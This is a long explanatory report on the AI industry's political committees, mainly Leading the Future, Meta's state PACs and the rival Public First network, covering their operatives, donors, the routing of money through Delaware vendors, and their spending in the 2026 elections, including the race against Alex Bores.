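# Leading the Future and Meta's super PACs: who runs them and how they spent in the 2026 elections

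## Who runs the groups and what a super PAC may do

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees that spends money to elect politicians friendly to the artificial intelligence industry and to defeat others. It launched in August 2025, claiming more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) also lists Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, angel investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity as supporters. Republican political consultant Zac Moffatt and Democratic political consultant Josh Vlasto run the network.

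Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds its own separate operation of four committees that work on state elections. The one with national reach, the American Technology Excellence Project, appeared a month after Leading the Future. According to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, it is run by the Republican operative Brian Baker and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm.

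Both operations were preparing for the November 2026 elections, and both complained that states were writing AI laws one by one.

### What each kind of group may do

Super PACs grew out of two court rulings. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations spend on elections independently of candidates, and a lower court soon applied the same reasoning to committees that pool such money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes how corporations and very rich individuals have since become a major and growing source of election spending. The Center campaigns to overturn *Citizens United*.

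A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to urge votes for or against a candidate, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with their campaigns. Uncoordinated spending of this kind is called an independent expenditure. Super PACs active in federal elections report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so most of what the public knows about Leading the Future's money comes from those filings.

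Meta's committees are instead Section 527 organisations, named after the part of the tax code that exempts political organisations from tax. Super PACs are also 527s, but people mostly use "527" for groups that stay out of federal races. These groups must name their donors to the tax authorities or to a state election agency. Deadlines and the level of detail differ from state to state, so tracing the money requires checking several sources. Journalists generally call Meta's committees super PACs anyway, and Axios used both that term and "nonfederal PAC" in the same article.

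A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may take part in politics within limits. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* sets out the rules. Election spending may not make up the majority of the group's work. The group need not report its donors, and it can keep even its totals private until it files an annual return. If it buys campaign ads in a federal race, it must tell the FEC, and if it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC must disclose the gift. That disclosure names only the nonprofit and not the people who funded it, which is why the term "dark money" is used. Leading the Future has a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI, which Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described as an offshoot for ads about issues and legislation.

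These rules give the hired operatives a good deal of power, because a candidate may not direct a super PAC's ads and the donors have companies to run. At Leading the Future, Moffatt and Vlasto are responsible for deciding which candidates to back, what the ads should be about and which firms to pay to make them. The forum post *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations* reproduces the opening of a July 2026 Politico profile of the two, which described them as overseeing the whole network of super PACs and nonprofits. FEC filings do not show how much a donor influences any particular choice.

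### The operatives

Moffatt worked at the Republican National Committee (RNC), founded the consulting firm Targeted Victory in 2009 and was digital director of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. The RNC later became a client of his firm. Stagwell, a marketing group, bought control of the firm in 2018 and in 2025 put Moffatt in charge of communications and advocacy worldwide.

Vlasto was press secretary to Chuck Schumer, now the Democratic leader in the Senate, and then chief of staff in the office of Andrew Cuomo, the former governor of New York. He is a partner in the firm Bamberger & Vlasto. He was also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which the AI donors set out to copy.

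Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Nathan Leamer* lists his earlier jobs as congressional aide, senior fellow at the R Street Institute (a free-market think tank) and policy adviser to Ajit Pai, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission in Donald Trump's first term. He then became vice president of public affairs at Targeted Victory.

He is one of several people in the network who used to work at that firm. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found that Jill Barclay, the legal president of Build American AI, was once a managing director there, and that another former executive, Josh Arnold, now lobbies on AI for Andreessen Horowitz. A companion investigation, Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it*, looked at an older project of Leamer's, the Digital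 First Project. It is part of American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) that a Targeted Victory vice president set up in 2022, and has no separate legal existence. American Resolve paid Targeted Victory $200,405 of the $266,405 it spent in 2022 and $344,038 of the $399,473 it spent in 2023.

These sums are small and predate Leading the Future, so they are not evidence of where the super PAC's money goes, but they show how a consulting firm can start a nonprofit and then become its main vendor. Leamer did not dispute the figures in the reply that Transformer printed. He objected that the publication's funders, including Open Philanthropy, want to stop American leadership in AI. Transformer does take money from donors who worry about AI risk, and it publishes a list of them, but the spending figures come from American Resolve's own tax filings.

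Jesse Hunt is a spokesman for Leading the Future, as in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). He appears to be the Jesse Hunt who spent a decade as a Republican spokesman. That Hunt worked on Jeb Bush's presidential campaign and was communications director for Senator Richard Burr's 2016 re-election campaign, according to announcements by the Republican Governors Association and the NRSC, the party's Senate campaign committee. He was then a spokesman for the party's House committee, its Senate committee and finally its governors' association. Both announcements were made years before the AI network existed, so this identification is based on his name and occupation.

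Baker's background is less clear. Axios, which first reported Meta's announcement, described him only as a "longtime Republican operative". The label "Trump advisor" comes from MediaPost's *Meta Launches National Super PAC To Fight AI Regulation*, which summarised the Axios story and gave no other source for the label. The same article says Meta is investing millions in Leading the Future, but no other published list of that group's backers includes Meta. The label is therefore best left out. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a Brian Baker advised the Republican senators Bob Dole and Richard Shelby and was later president of Ending Spending Action Fund, a super PAC founded by the billionaire Joe Ricketts. He may well be the same man, but neither account confirms it.

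The one documented link between the two operations is that Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory, has worked for Meta. In March 2022 the Washington Post obtained internal emails showing that Meta was paying the firm for a national campaign against its competitor TikTok. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the story, as *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022). The firm placed opinion pieces and letters in regional newspapers and pushed stories about dangerous TikTok trends, some of which had started on Facebook. One director wrote that "while Meta is the current punching bag, TikTok is the real threat". Meta confirmed the hiring to Fortune (2022), and Targeted Victory said it had represented Meta for several years. This evidence dates from 2022 and does not show that the firm has any part in Meta's election committees.

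### Why each side hires from both parties

Each Republican works with a Democratic counterpart, Moffatt with Vlasto and Baker with the firm Hilltop. No law requires this pairing, and a committee run entirely by Republicans could legally buy ads in a Democratic primary. The pairing is practical, because most US House seats are safe for one party, so the primary often decides who wins, and a primary candidate gains little from the open support of the other party's consultants. Pollsters and ad makers also tend to work for only one party.

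Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission, and each can take part in a primary under its own name. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by mid-March 2026 American Mission accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related PAC spending in Texas's congressional races. In May the network endorsed three House Democrats who were facing primaries, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). All three had said that AI needs some regulation, so the network evidently did not require candidates to oppose all AI rules.

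### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future's founders had Fairshake in mind as an example when they launched the group, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) made the same comparison in its headline. Fairshake raised money from a few crypto companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, and used it in the 2024 elections to help friendly candidates in both parties and attack unfriendly ones. Press figures for the effort range from $130 million to about $200 million.

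Fairshake spent $10 million against its best-known target, Katie Porter, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in California. The television ads did not mention cryptocurrency. They called her a "bully" and a "con" and falsely implied that she had recently taken campaign money from drug and oil companies, according to an October 2024 New Yorker article that Coinlive reposted. Porter finished third with 15 percent of the vote. People familiar with Fairshake told the magazine that its supporters did not care very much about Porter herself and that the intent went beyond damaging her, which suggests that the spending was also meant to get other politicians' attention.

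Fairshake's effect on the election results is less clear. Porter had polled well early on, but she was running against Adam Schiff, who went on to win the seat. Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator whose defeat is usually listed first among Fairshake's successes, was a Democrat in a state that Trump carried easily. But a politician deciding how to vote on a crypto bill can fear such spending without proof that it changes results, and the new Congress did pass laws the industry wanted.

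The model also included a separate advocacy group, Stand With Crypto, which gave candidates letter grades and organised supporters to write to and call their representatives. Logan Dobson, a vice president at Targeted Victory, ran it. Build American AI has sent candidates its own questionnaire. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* notes that the strategist Chris Lehane often gets the credit for designing the overall crypto strategy. Lehane, now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, discussed the idea of an AI super PAC with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs before Leading the Future existed.

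The AI groups also adopted the practice of running ads unrelated to their industry. The Brennan Center, which studies voting and campaign finance, says such ads have become routine among AI and crypto spenders.

### One national framework or fifty sets of rules

The groups' stated aim is to avoid a patchwork of AI regulations. In their launch statement, Moffatt and Vlasto warned of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". By April 2026 their wording was more positive. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that they promised to judge candidates on their commitment to "advancing a national regulatory framework on AI". Meta's vice president of public policy, Brian Rice, also spoke of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations".

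The legal tool for this is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress had failed to pass such a law shortly before Leading the Future launched. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium, but the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. Trump endorsed preemption that November and signed an executive order on it in December, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state's law, so the industry still needed votes in Congress.

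Meta's committees work at the state level. Legislators there cannot preempt AI laws, but they can decline to pass them, and the committees exist to elect legislators who will. Meta said that states had introduced 1,100 tech policy proposals in 2025 alone. That number overstates the patchwork of state AI laws, because most bills never become law and not all of these were about AI. The concern is still reasonable, because an AI model is the same product in Ohio as in New York, and conflicting duties in several states impose real costs on a developer. The groups add that such costs would help China catch up.

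The case for state laws starts from how little Congress has done. *Paying for Power*, published by The Reform Compass, an advocacy newsletter hostile to the industry, argues that the moratorium failed because it took authority away from the states without putting meaningful federal safeguards in its place. In April 2026 a group of advocacy organisations asked Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support, citing harms to children, lost jobs and deepfakes. They want to keep laws like New York's RAISE Act, which places safety requirements on developers of the most capable models. Part of the industry agrees with them. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

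Much therefore depends on what the national framework would contain and when it would arrive. Leading the Future says it supports "sensible guardrails", according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Much of the objection would no longer apply if Congress passed strong rules together with preemption, but preemption alone would leave developers with no state or federal safety laws to follow. Axios judged in September 2025 that Washington was unlikely to pass significant tech regulation soon, so preemption without federal rules is hard to rule out.

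### Relations with the White House

The network's policy positions were close to the Trump administration's from the start. The Wall Street Journal reported at the launch that the network would mostly agree with David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, who has criticised "AI doomers" and wants the private sector to lead. Leamer was reportedly at the White House shortly before Trump endorsed preemption.

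The White House still disliked the group. NBC News Clone's *'Slap in the face'*, an unofficial copy of an October 2025 NBC News report, quotes an official complaining that nobody consulted the White House before the launch. Officials were angriest that the money might help Democrats win the House and that a former Schumer aide would help spend it. "Any group run by Schumer acolytes will not have the blessing of the president," the official said, and advised donors to think twice. A second person called the project a slap in the face. Both spoke anonymously, and the report includes no on-the-record comment from Trump.

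The threat seems to have had little effect. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave again in early 2026, and the network kept endorsing Democrats. Sacks welcomed a competitor, Innovation Council Action, which former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich announced in March 2026. The 501(c)(4) claimed $100 million and planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda. Sacks left the White House for the president's council of science advisers that year, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) found a former colleague still pushing preemption there in June. Almost three months after Innovation Council Action was announced, Transformer searched federal and state records for spending by the group and found none. A spokesperson replied that earlier reports about its spending and structure remained accurate.

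## Where Leading the Future's money comes from and how it moves

Leading the Future's finances are much better documented than Innovation Council Action's. Its money comes from a handful of donors, who give to the lead super PAC, also named Leading the Future. The lead super PAC passes most of the money to its affiliates, which pay two companies registered in Delaware to arrange the ads. Public filings give a lot of detail about the donors but much less about who ultimately gets paid. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, raises and spends its money separately and discloses very little.

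### The donors

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's filings, gives the dates of most of the gifts. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog sent to the FEC in May, gives the other dates.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each |
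| September 12, 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each |
| October 21, 2025 | Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 |
| 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |
| 2025 | Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| February 11, 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each |

These gifts total $75.85 million, and all but $850,000 came from four people. Andreessen and Horowitz have given $25 million each, and the Brockmans have given $25 million together.

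The group has claimed much more. It has cited $125 million, and in April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported. But the lead super PAC took in only $75.8 million through June 30, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). That is slightly more than the total of its gifts in the table, probably because it includes bank interest.

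Part of the gap is a pledge: the group expected $50 million from the Brockmans and has received half of it. Subtracting the known gifts and the Brockmans' unpaid $25 million from $140 million leaves about $39 million that doesn't appear in federal filings. It could be gifts that donors made directly to state committees, more pledges, or undisclosed gifts to Build American AI, a nonprofit that counts as an affiliated group.

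Other people have reached $125 million by counting Andreessen Horowitz's money twice. When a partnership gives to a super PAC, the FEC form lists the gift under the firm's name and then lists each partner's share below it. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January to March, shows $25 million from the firm's management company, followed by $12.5 million each for Horowitz and Andreessen, marked as attributions. The form's total is $25 million, but adding up the three lines gives $50 million.

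Campaign Legal Center's complaint makes this mistake, listing $25 million from each founder and a further $50 million from their firm. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) also gives $125 million as the amount received. Without the duplicate $50 million, both totals fall to about $75 million. The error is easy to miss because Leading the Future has itself used the $125 million figure.

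### From the lead super PAC to the affiliates

Leading the Future began 2026 with $39.3 million. It received the $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz on February 11 and earned $225,222 in interest in the first quarter. On February 24 it gave $5 million to Think Big and $5 million to American Mission, and on March 4 it gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee. It ended March with $51.1 million on hand.

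The remaining $351,524 of its spending covered running costs. Roughly $279,000 of this went to Prusik Partners, a company with an address in Henderson, Nevada, for legal fees and for strategy, management and communications consulting. The filing lists neither Moffatt's firm nor Vlasto's as a payee and does not identify Prusik's owners, so it does not show what the two men earn from the network.

The lead super PAC holds the money and distributes it, and had reported no independent expenditures of its own by the end of April. Koltai found that it had disbursed about $52 million by the eve of the November election, including $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission.

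These transfers are public, but they put one more step between a donor and an ad. Think Big's filings list money from Leading the Future and Ron Conway, so a reader has to open Leading the Future's filings to find Andreessen or Brockman. The ads run under the affiliates' names. The same few people ultimately paid for both a Think Big online ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission ad that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Transfers also make totals less reliable, because they can be mistakenly counted as new money. Citation Needed's combined figure of $80.8 million is about $5 million higher than its own list of donors, apparently for this reason.

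The Florida transfer moves the money out of the federal system. The FEC form records a $3 million gift to a non-federal committee but not how that committee spent it, which is reported in Florida's own campaign finance database. Campaign Legal Center searched that database and found that Leading the Future was American Mission Florida's only contributor. Apart from a bank, the committee had paid only one company, Summit Ridge Media Group.

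### The Delaware companies

American Mission sends nearly all of its money to Summit Ridge, and Think Big uses a similar company, Lantern Production Consultants. The Intercept reported in October 2026 that the network had routed more than $30 million through the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, puts American Mission's payments to Summit Ridge at $17.4 million since December 2025 and Think Big's payments to Lantern at $21.3 million.

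A typical filing from July 2026 shows what the arrangement conceals. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists $48,951.63 for text messages and $7,500 for media production in support of Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican. It discloses the candidate, dates, amounts and general purpose, but the only payee is Summit Ridge, at a mailbox in Reno, so the public can't tell who wrote or sent the texts or what each firm charged.

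Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint against American Mission and Think Big on May 5, 2026. It alleges that Lantern and Summit Ridge, two companies the super PACs paid, are shells. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying ads, and both use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website or appears to have clients outside the network. At the time of the complaint, Think Big had paid Lantern $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of its total spending, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge about 95 percent of its own.

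The range of services is also odd for such new companies. Lantern supposedly provided polling, research, direct mail, cable advertising, texting and several kinds of consulting, which campaigns normally buy from different specialists. Several of Think Big's payments are round sums plus $25, such as $20,025 for strategy consulting and $170,025 for polling, and one entry is a $25 processing fee. The extra $25 looks like a bank charge for forwarding money, although a genuine contractor could also pass such charges on to its client.

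The law requires a political committee to report the name and address of everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. The law is less clear about subcontractors. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC decided that a committee need not list the firms its media vendor hires. It based this on the fact that the vendor was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that none of this is true of Summit Ridge and Lantern.

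The FEC has enforced the rule before. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, paid a phone-bank company through his media vendor to keep the company off his reports, because it had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to hide payments to an Iowa state senator. Investigators knew who the hidden payee was in both cases, but here nobody outside the network does. The complaint has no direct evidence of who owns or runs the two companies. It relies on dates, addresses and the companies' lack of other customers.

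A precedent also favours the super PACs. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about MAGA PAC, partly because they held that a committee must name subcontractors only when the company it pays directly merely passes the money on. Campaign Legal Center considers this reading wrong and has challenged the dismissal in court. Under the commissioners' reading, Leading the Future could win if the companies do any real work choosing and supervising vendors.

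Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that the network may conceal its vendors' names because the vendors don't want publicity for working against AI regulation, or fear losing clients if their own party learns that they work for a bipartisan group. Both motives are plausible, but without the names, the public can't check whether a vendor works for both a candidate and a super PAC, which can be a sign of illegal coordination. The filings also don't show whether any of the money reaches firms connected to the network's own operatives. No evidence has emerged of illegal coordination or of payments to such firms.

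Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal, and it did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. The FEC is unlikely to rule soon. It had too few commissioners to act on complaints when The Intercept published its article, and WyoFile reported in a story about another super PAC that the shortage had lasted more than a year.

### Build American AI

The Delaware companies at least appear in FEC filings. As a 501(c)(4), Build American AI mostly does not.

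Its largest known project was a $10 million campaign in 2025, run jointly with Leading the Future, to urge Congress to preempt state AI laws. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the super PACs had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025 and still had $49.6 million, so they had spent little more than $1 million between them. If the campaign cost anything close to $10 million, most of the money must have come from sources other than the super PACs, and those sources are not publicly known.

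Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired in May 2026 that the group was also funding lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry and present Chinese AI as a threat. The agency that ran the campaign told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. If so, there is little separation between the nonprofit and the people who run the super PACs.

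In June the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and Lorenz exposed several anonymous accounts on X as sock puppets, accounts whose operators pose as unconnected members of the public. Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind them, but that does not settle who approved the posts. The public can't look up the vendor's contract, because a nonprofit of this kind does not itemise such payments for the FEC.

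The network's main opponent, Public First Action, is also a 501(c)(4). Anthropic's gifts to it now total $40 million, and the group had passed more than $24 million to its three super PACs by the time of the election, Koltai found. The same gap in the disclosure rules applies to both sides, and the public knows about Anthropic's money because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

### OpenAI's role

Whether OpenAI funds the network is disputed, but its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, was one of several people who advised on setting up Leading the Future, its partisan affiliates and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also believe that he picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked.

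The claim that OpenAI paid comes from Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI. On May 3, 2026, he told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", but that they deal with Moffatt and Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, which funds his group.

Both organisations deny it. Jesse Hunt said that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make the decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI, and that Lehane was not currently involved.

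On June 1 OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). In it, the company says that it has made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations". It also says that groups active on AI should not use astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one. Build American AI made its admission about the X accounts days later.

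The statement leaves out Lehane's part in the founding. It denies donations only to super PACs, but the spokesperson's denial covers nonprofits too. The simplest explanation is that Leamer was using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, which would fit the FEC filings, since they list the Brockmans and never the company. It is still revealing that a senior person in the network thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's when the company was telling its staff and Congress that the two were separate. Hunt's statement does not really contradict Leamer's remark about donors having a say, because donors can have influence without making the final decision.

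Transformer also points out that the network's positions moved towards OpenAI's. After OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a fairly strong Illinois AI safety bill, Build American AI endorsed it too. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against Alex Bores, the act's co-author. Another group that Andreessen Horowitz backs had opposed both measures. But SB 315 had already passed the legislature and New York had already adopted the RAISE Act, so the network gave up little by endorsing them. The network could also have been responding to public opinion.

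### Staff protest and Brockman's second gift

OpenAI's employees had been complaining about this for some time. In May 2026 they pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a meeting that one of them described as tense. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the June 1 statement to staff that day. Some welcomed it, including Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, who said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future.

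Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack about his own donations. He said he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) also quotes him as saying he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it". He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had no plans to give more "at this time". The message did not become public until September 30, when the New York Times published it.

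The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports tighter AI rules, credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's decision to back out of the second $25 million donation. The group has an obvious interest in that explanation, but Brockman's own message supports it, since the reason he gave was the effect on his colleagues. However, the money was already late by the time of the May meeting. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had told the Times in February that it would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. The protest may have led Brockman to cancel a donation that was already late.

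Some employees went further and funded the other side. Seven of them gave the Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000, Fearn reported in July. Of this, $200,000 came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores. Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each. These sums are small next to the Brockmans' $25 million, and the Guardrails Alliance had raised only about $742,000 by the end of June. The gifts embarrassed OpenAI mainly because several of the donors work on AI safety.

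Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that Leading the Future's October filings showed no new donations between July and September, from the Brockmans or anyone else. The group had trouble attracting new money, but the network still had about $34 million in its accounts shortly before the election, so Hashim and Irwin overstate its financial problems when they describe it as in "dire straits".

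Donations after September 30 are harder to trace. Late in the campaign, the network created another super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that it had spent $2.51 million by December 1, all of it supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. The tracker's fundraising figures ended at September 30, when the committee had not reported raising any money, so voters who saw the advertising could not look up who had paid, or promised to pay, for it.

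## How Leading the Future picks races and how its candidates fared

Leading the Future spends fairly small sums supporting many candidates who are likely to win anyway, which earns it some goodwill in the next Congress. It also spent heavily to defeat one opponent, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, apparently as a warning to other politicians. In its launch press release, quoted by the magazine The Argument, the group said it would support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and "oppose those that do not".

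### Backing likely winners

By late June 2026 the network had taken part in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted in July counted 28 candidates the network had backed. Of those, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Illinois Democrat Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost.

AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win, as the trade group founder Adam Kovacevich explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). This makes the record less impressive, because a group that backed incumbents in safe seats could win almost every race without changing any result.

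A super PAC still has reasons to spend on candidates who are almost certain to win. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, calls this the "back the winners" strategy. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), she argues that small sums for these candidates buy or reward loyalty and raise the group's win rate, which makes the group look more dangerous to cross. Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune that the spending "will certainly have an effect" on how members of Congress vote. Election results can't confirm that prediction because it concerns future legislation.

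The ads usually avoided the subject the donors cared about. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups ran television ads and sent out fliers that only occasionally alluded to their industries. Most of the messages promised to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies. AI would have been a poor selling point, since 57 percent of voters in an NBC News poll that month thought its risks outweighed its benefits. But the groups' spending became an issue in Illinois, which brought AI into the campaign anyway.

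### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Representative Jerrold Nadler was giving up the seat, which is safe for Democrats, so the June 23 Democratic primary would in effect choose his successor.

*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) attributes the attack to anger over Bores's legislation, the kind of state law that the network wants Congress to override.

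Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when the network made him its first target, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Attacking an outsider has some logic, because he is easier to beat and the group can take credit for his loss. But the attack also gave a little-known assemblyman a powerful enemy whom many Manhattan Democrats disliked. Bores told Semafor that his attackers "sound terrified", and he campaigned as the man who would stand up to them. He also made the attack a reason to vote for him, warning that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI.

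Before the ads appeared, Bores predicted that they would avoid AI, because polls showed broad support for safety rules. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he said, "because they're in the wrong." *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) judges that he was mostly right, but the first ad, a 42-second spot, did attack his bill, the RAISE Act. Bores was also vulnerable because he had once worked for Palantir, though he said he quit during Trump's first term over the company's work on immigration enforcement. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's donors.

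### Public First's answer

The biggest response to Leading the Future came from Public First, a rival network with a similar structure that wants stronger AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, helps lead its nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit is tied to three super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

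Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the main known source of the money and has given $40 million. In February 2026 it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy (WYSU, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Sledge also reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. This restriction probably matters less than it seems, because a restricted gift can pay for a nonprofit's other work and free up more of its remaining money for its super PACs.

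The two networks disagree about policy, and their donors are also business rivals. White told WYSU that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". In The Daily Signal's *The New Kingmakers*, Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, a campaign finance watchdog, said of the Bores race that "the candidates were secondary".

Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Rogelberg puts the total for all the groups that favour AI safety rules at $19 million. Most of the difference probably came from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor who had pledged $3.5 million of his own money.

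### Did the money beat Bores?

Micah Lasher, another Democratic state assemblyman, won with about 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second with about 35 percent, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

Leading the Future opposed Bores, and he lost, although AI money in the race favoured Bores by about two to one. Lasher was already the expected winner, and he had about $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Together with Leading the Future's spending, that put about $18 million on Lasher's side, so outside money was close to even overall.

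The ads may still have mattered, since moving just over 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher would have been enough to decide the race. But the attack also brought Bores national publicity and probably much of the $19 million. Without it, he would have had less of both, and I don't know whether he would still have finished second.

Even on the most generous reading, the network's spending gained it little on policy. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same sort of regulation as Bores. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he told the AI companies on election night.

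The other possible benefit was deterrence. Kovacevich thinks these campaigns are partly meant to warn politicians that they will become targets if they regulate AI without the industry's input. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the pro-regulation group Encode AI, argues that the money for Bores ruined this plan, and that politicians no longer seem particularly afraid of Leading the Future. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Calvin and Carson were both on the losing side, so they had good reason to look for something positive in the result.

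Politicians' later actions are better evidence. In September, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) described Bores trying to get the Democratic Party to agree on an AI policy. By November, New York had a proposal for a second and stronger RAISE Act, so the attack had not ended the push for AI regulation in Bores's own state. It is hard to know how many legislators elsewhere quietly dropped a bill.

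### Other safety-minded candidates

The network does not seem to have tried this again. One plausible target was Scott Wiener, a California state senator who ran for Congress in 2026 and had written SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Another was Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat who ran against the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans with support from safety-minded donors. Both won, and neither White's election results nor *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics, lists any Leading the Future spending against them.

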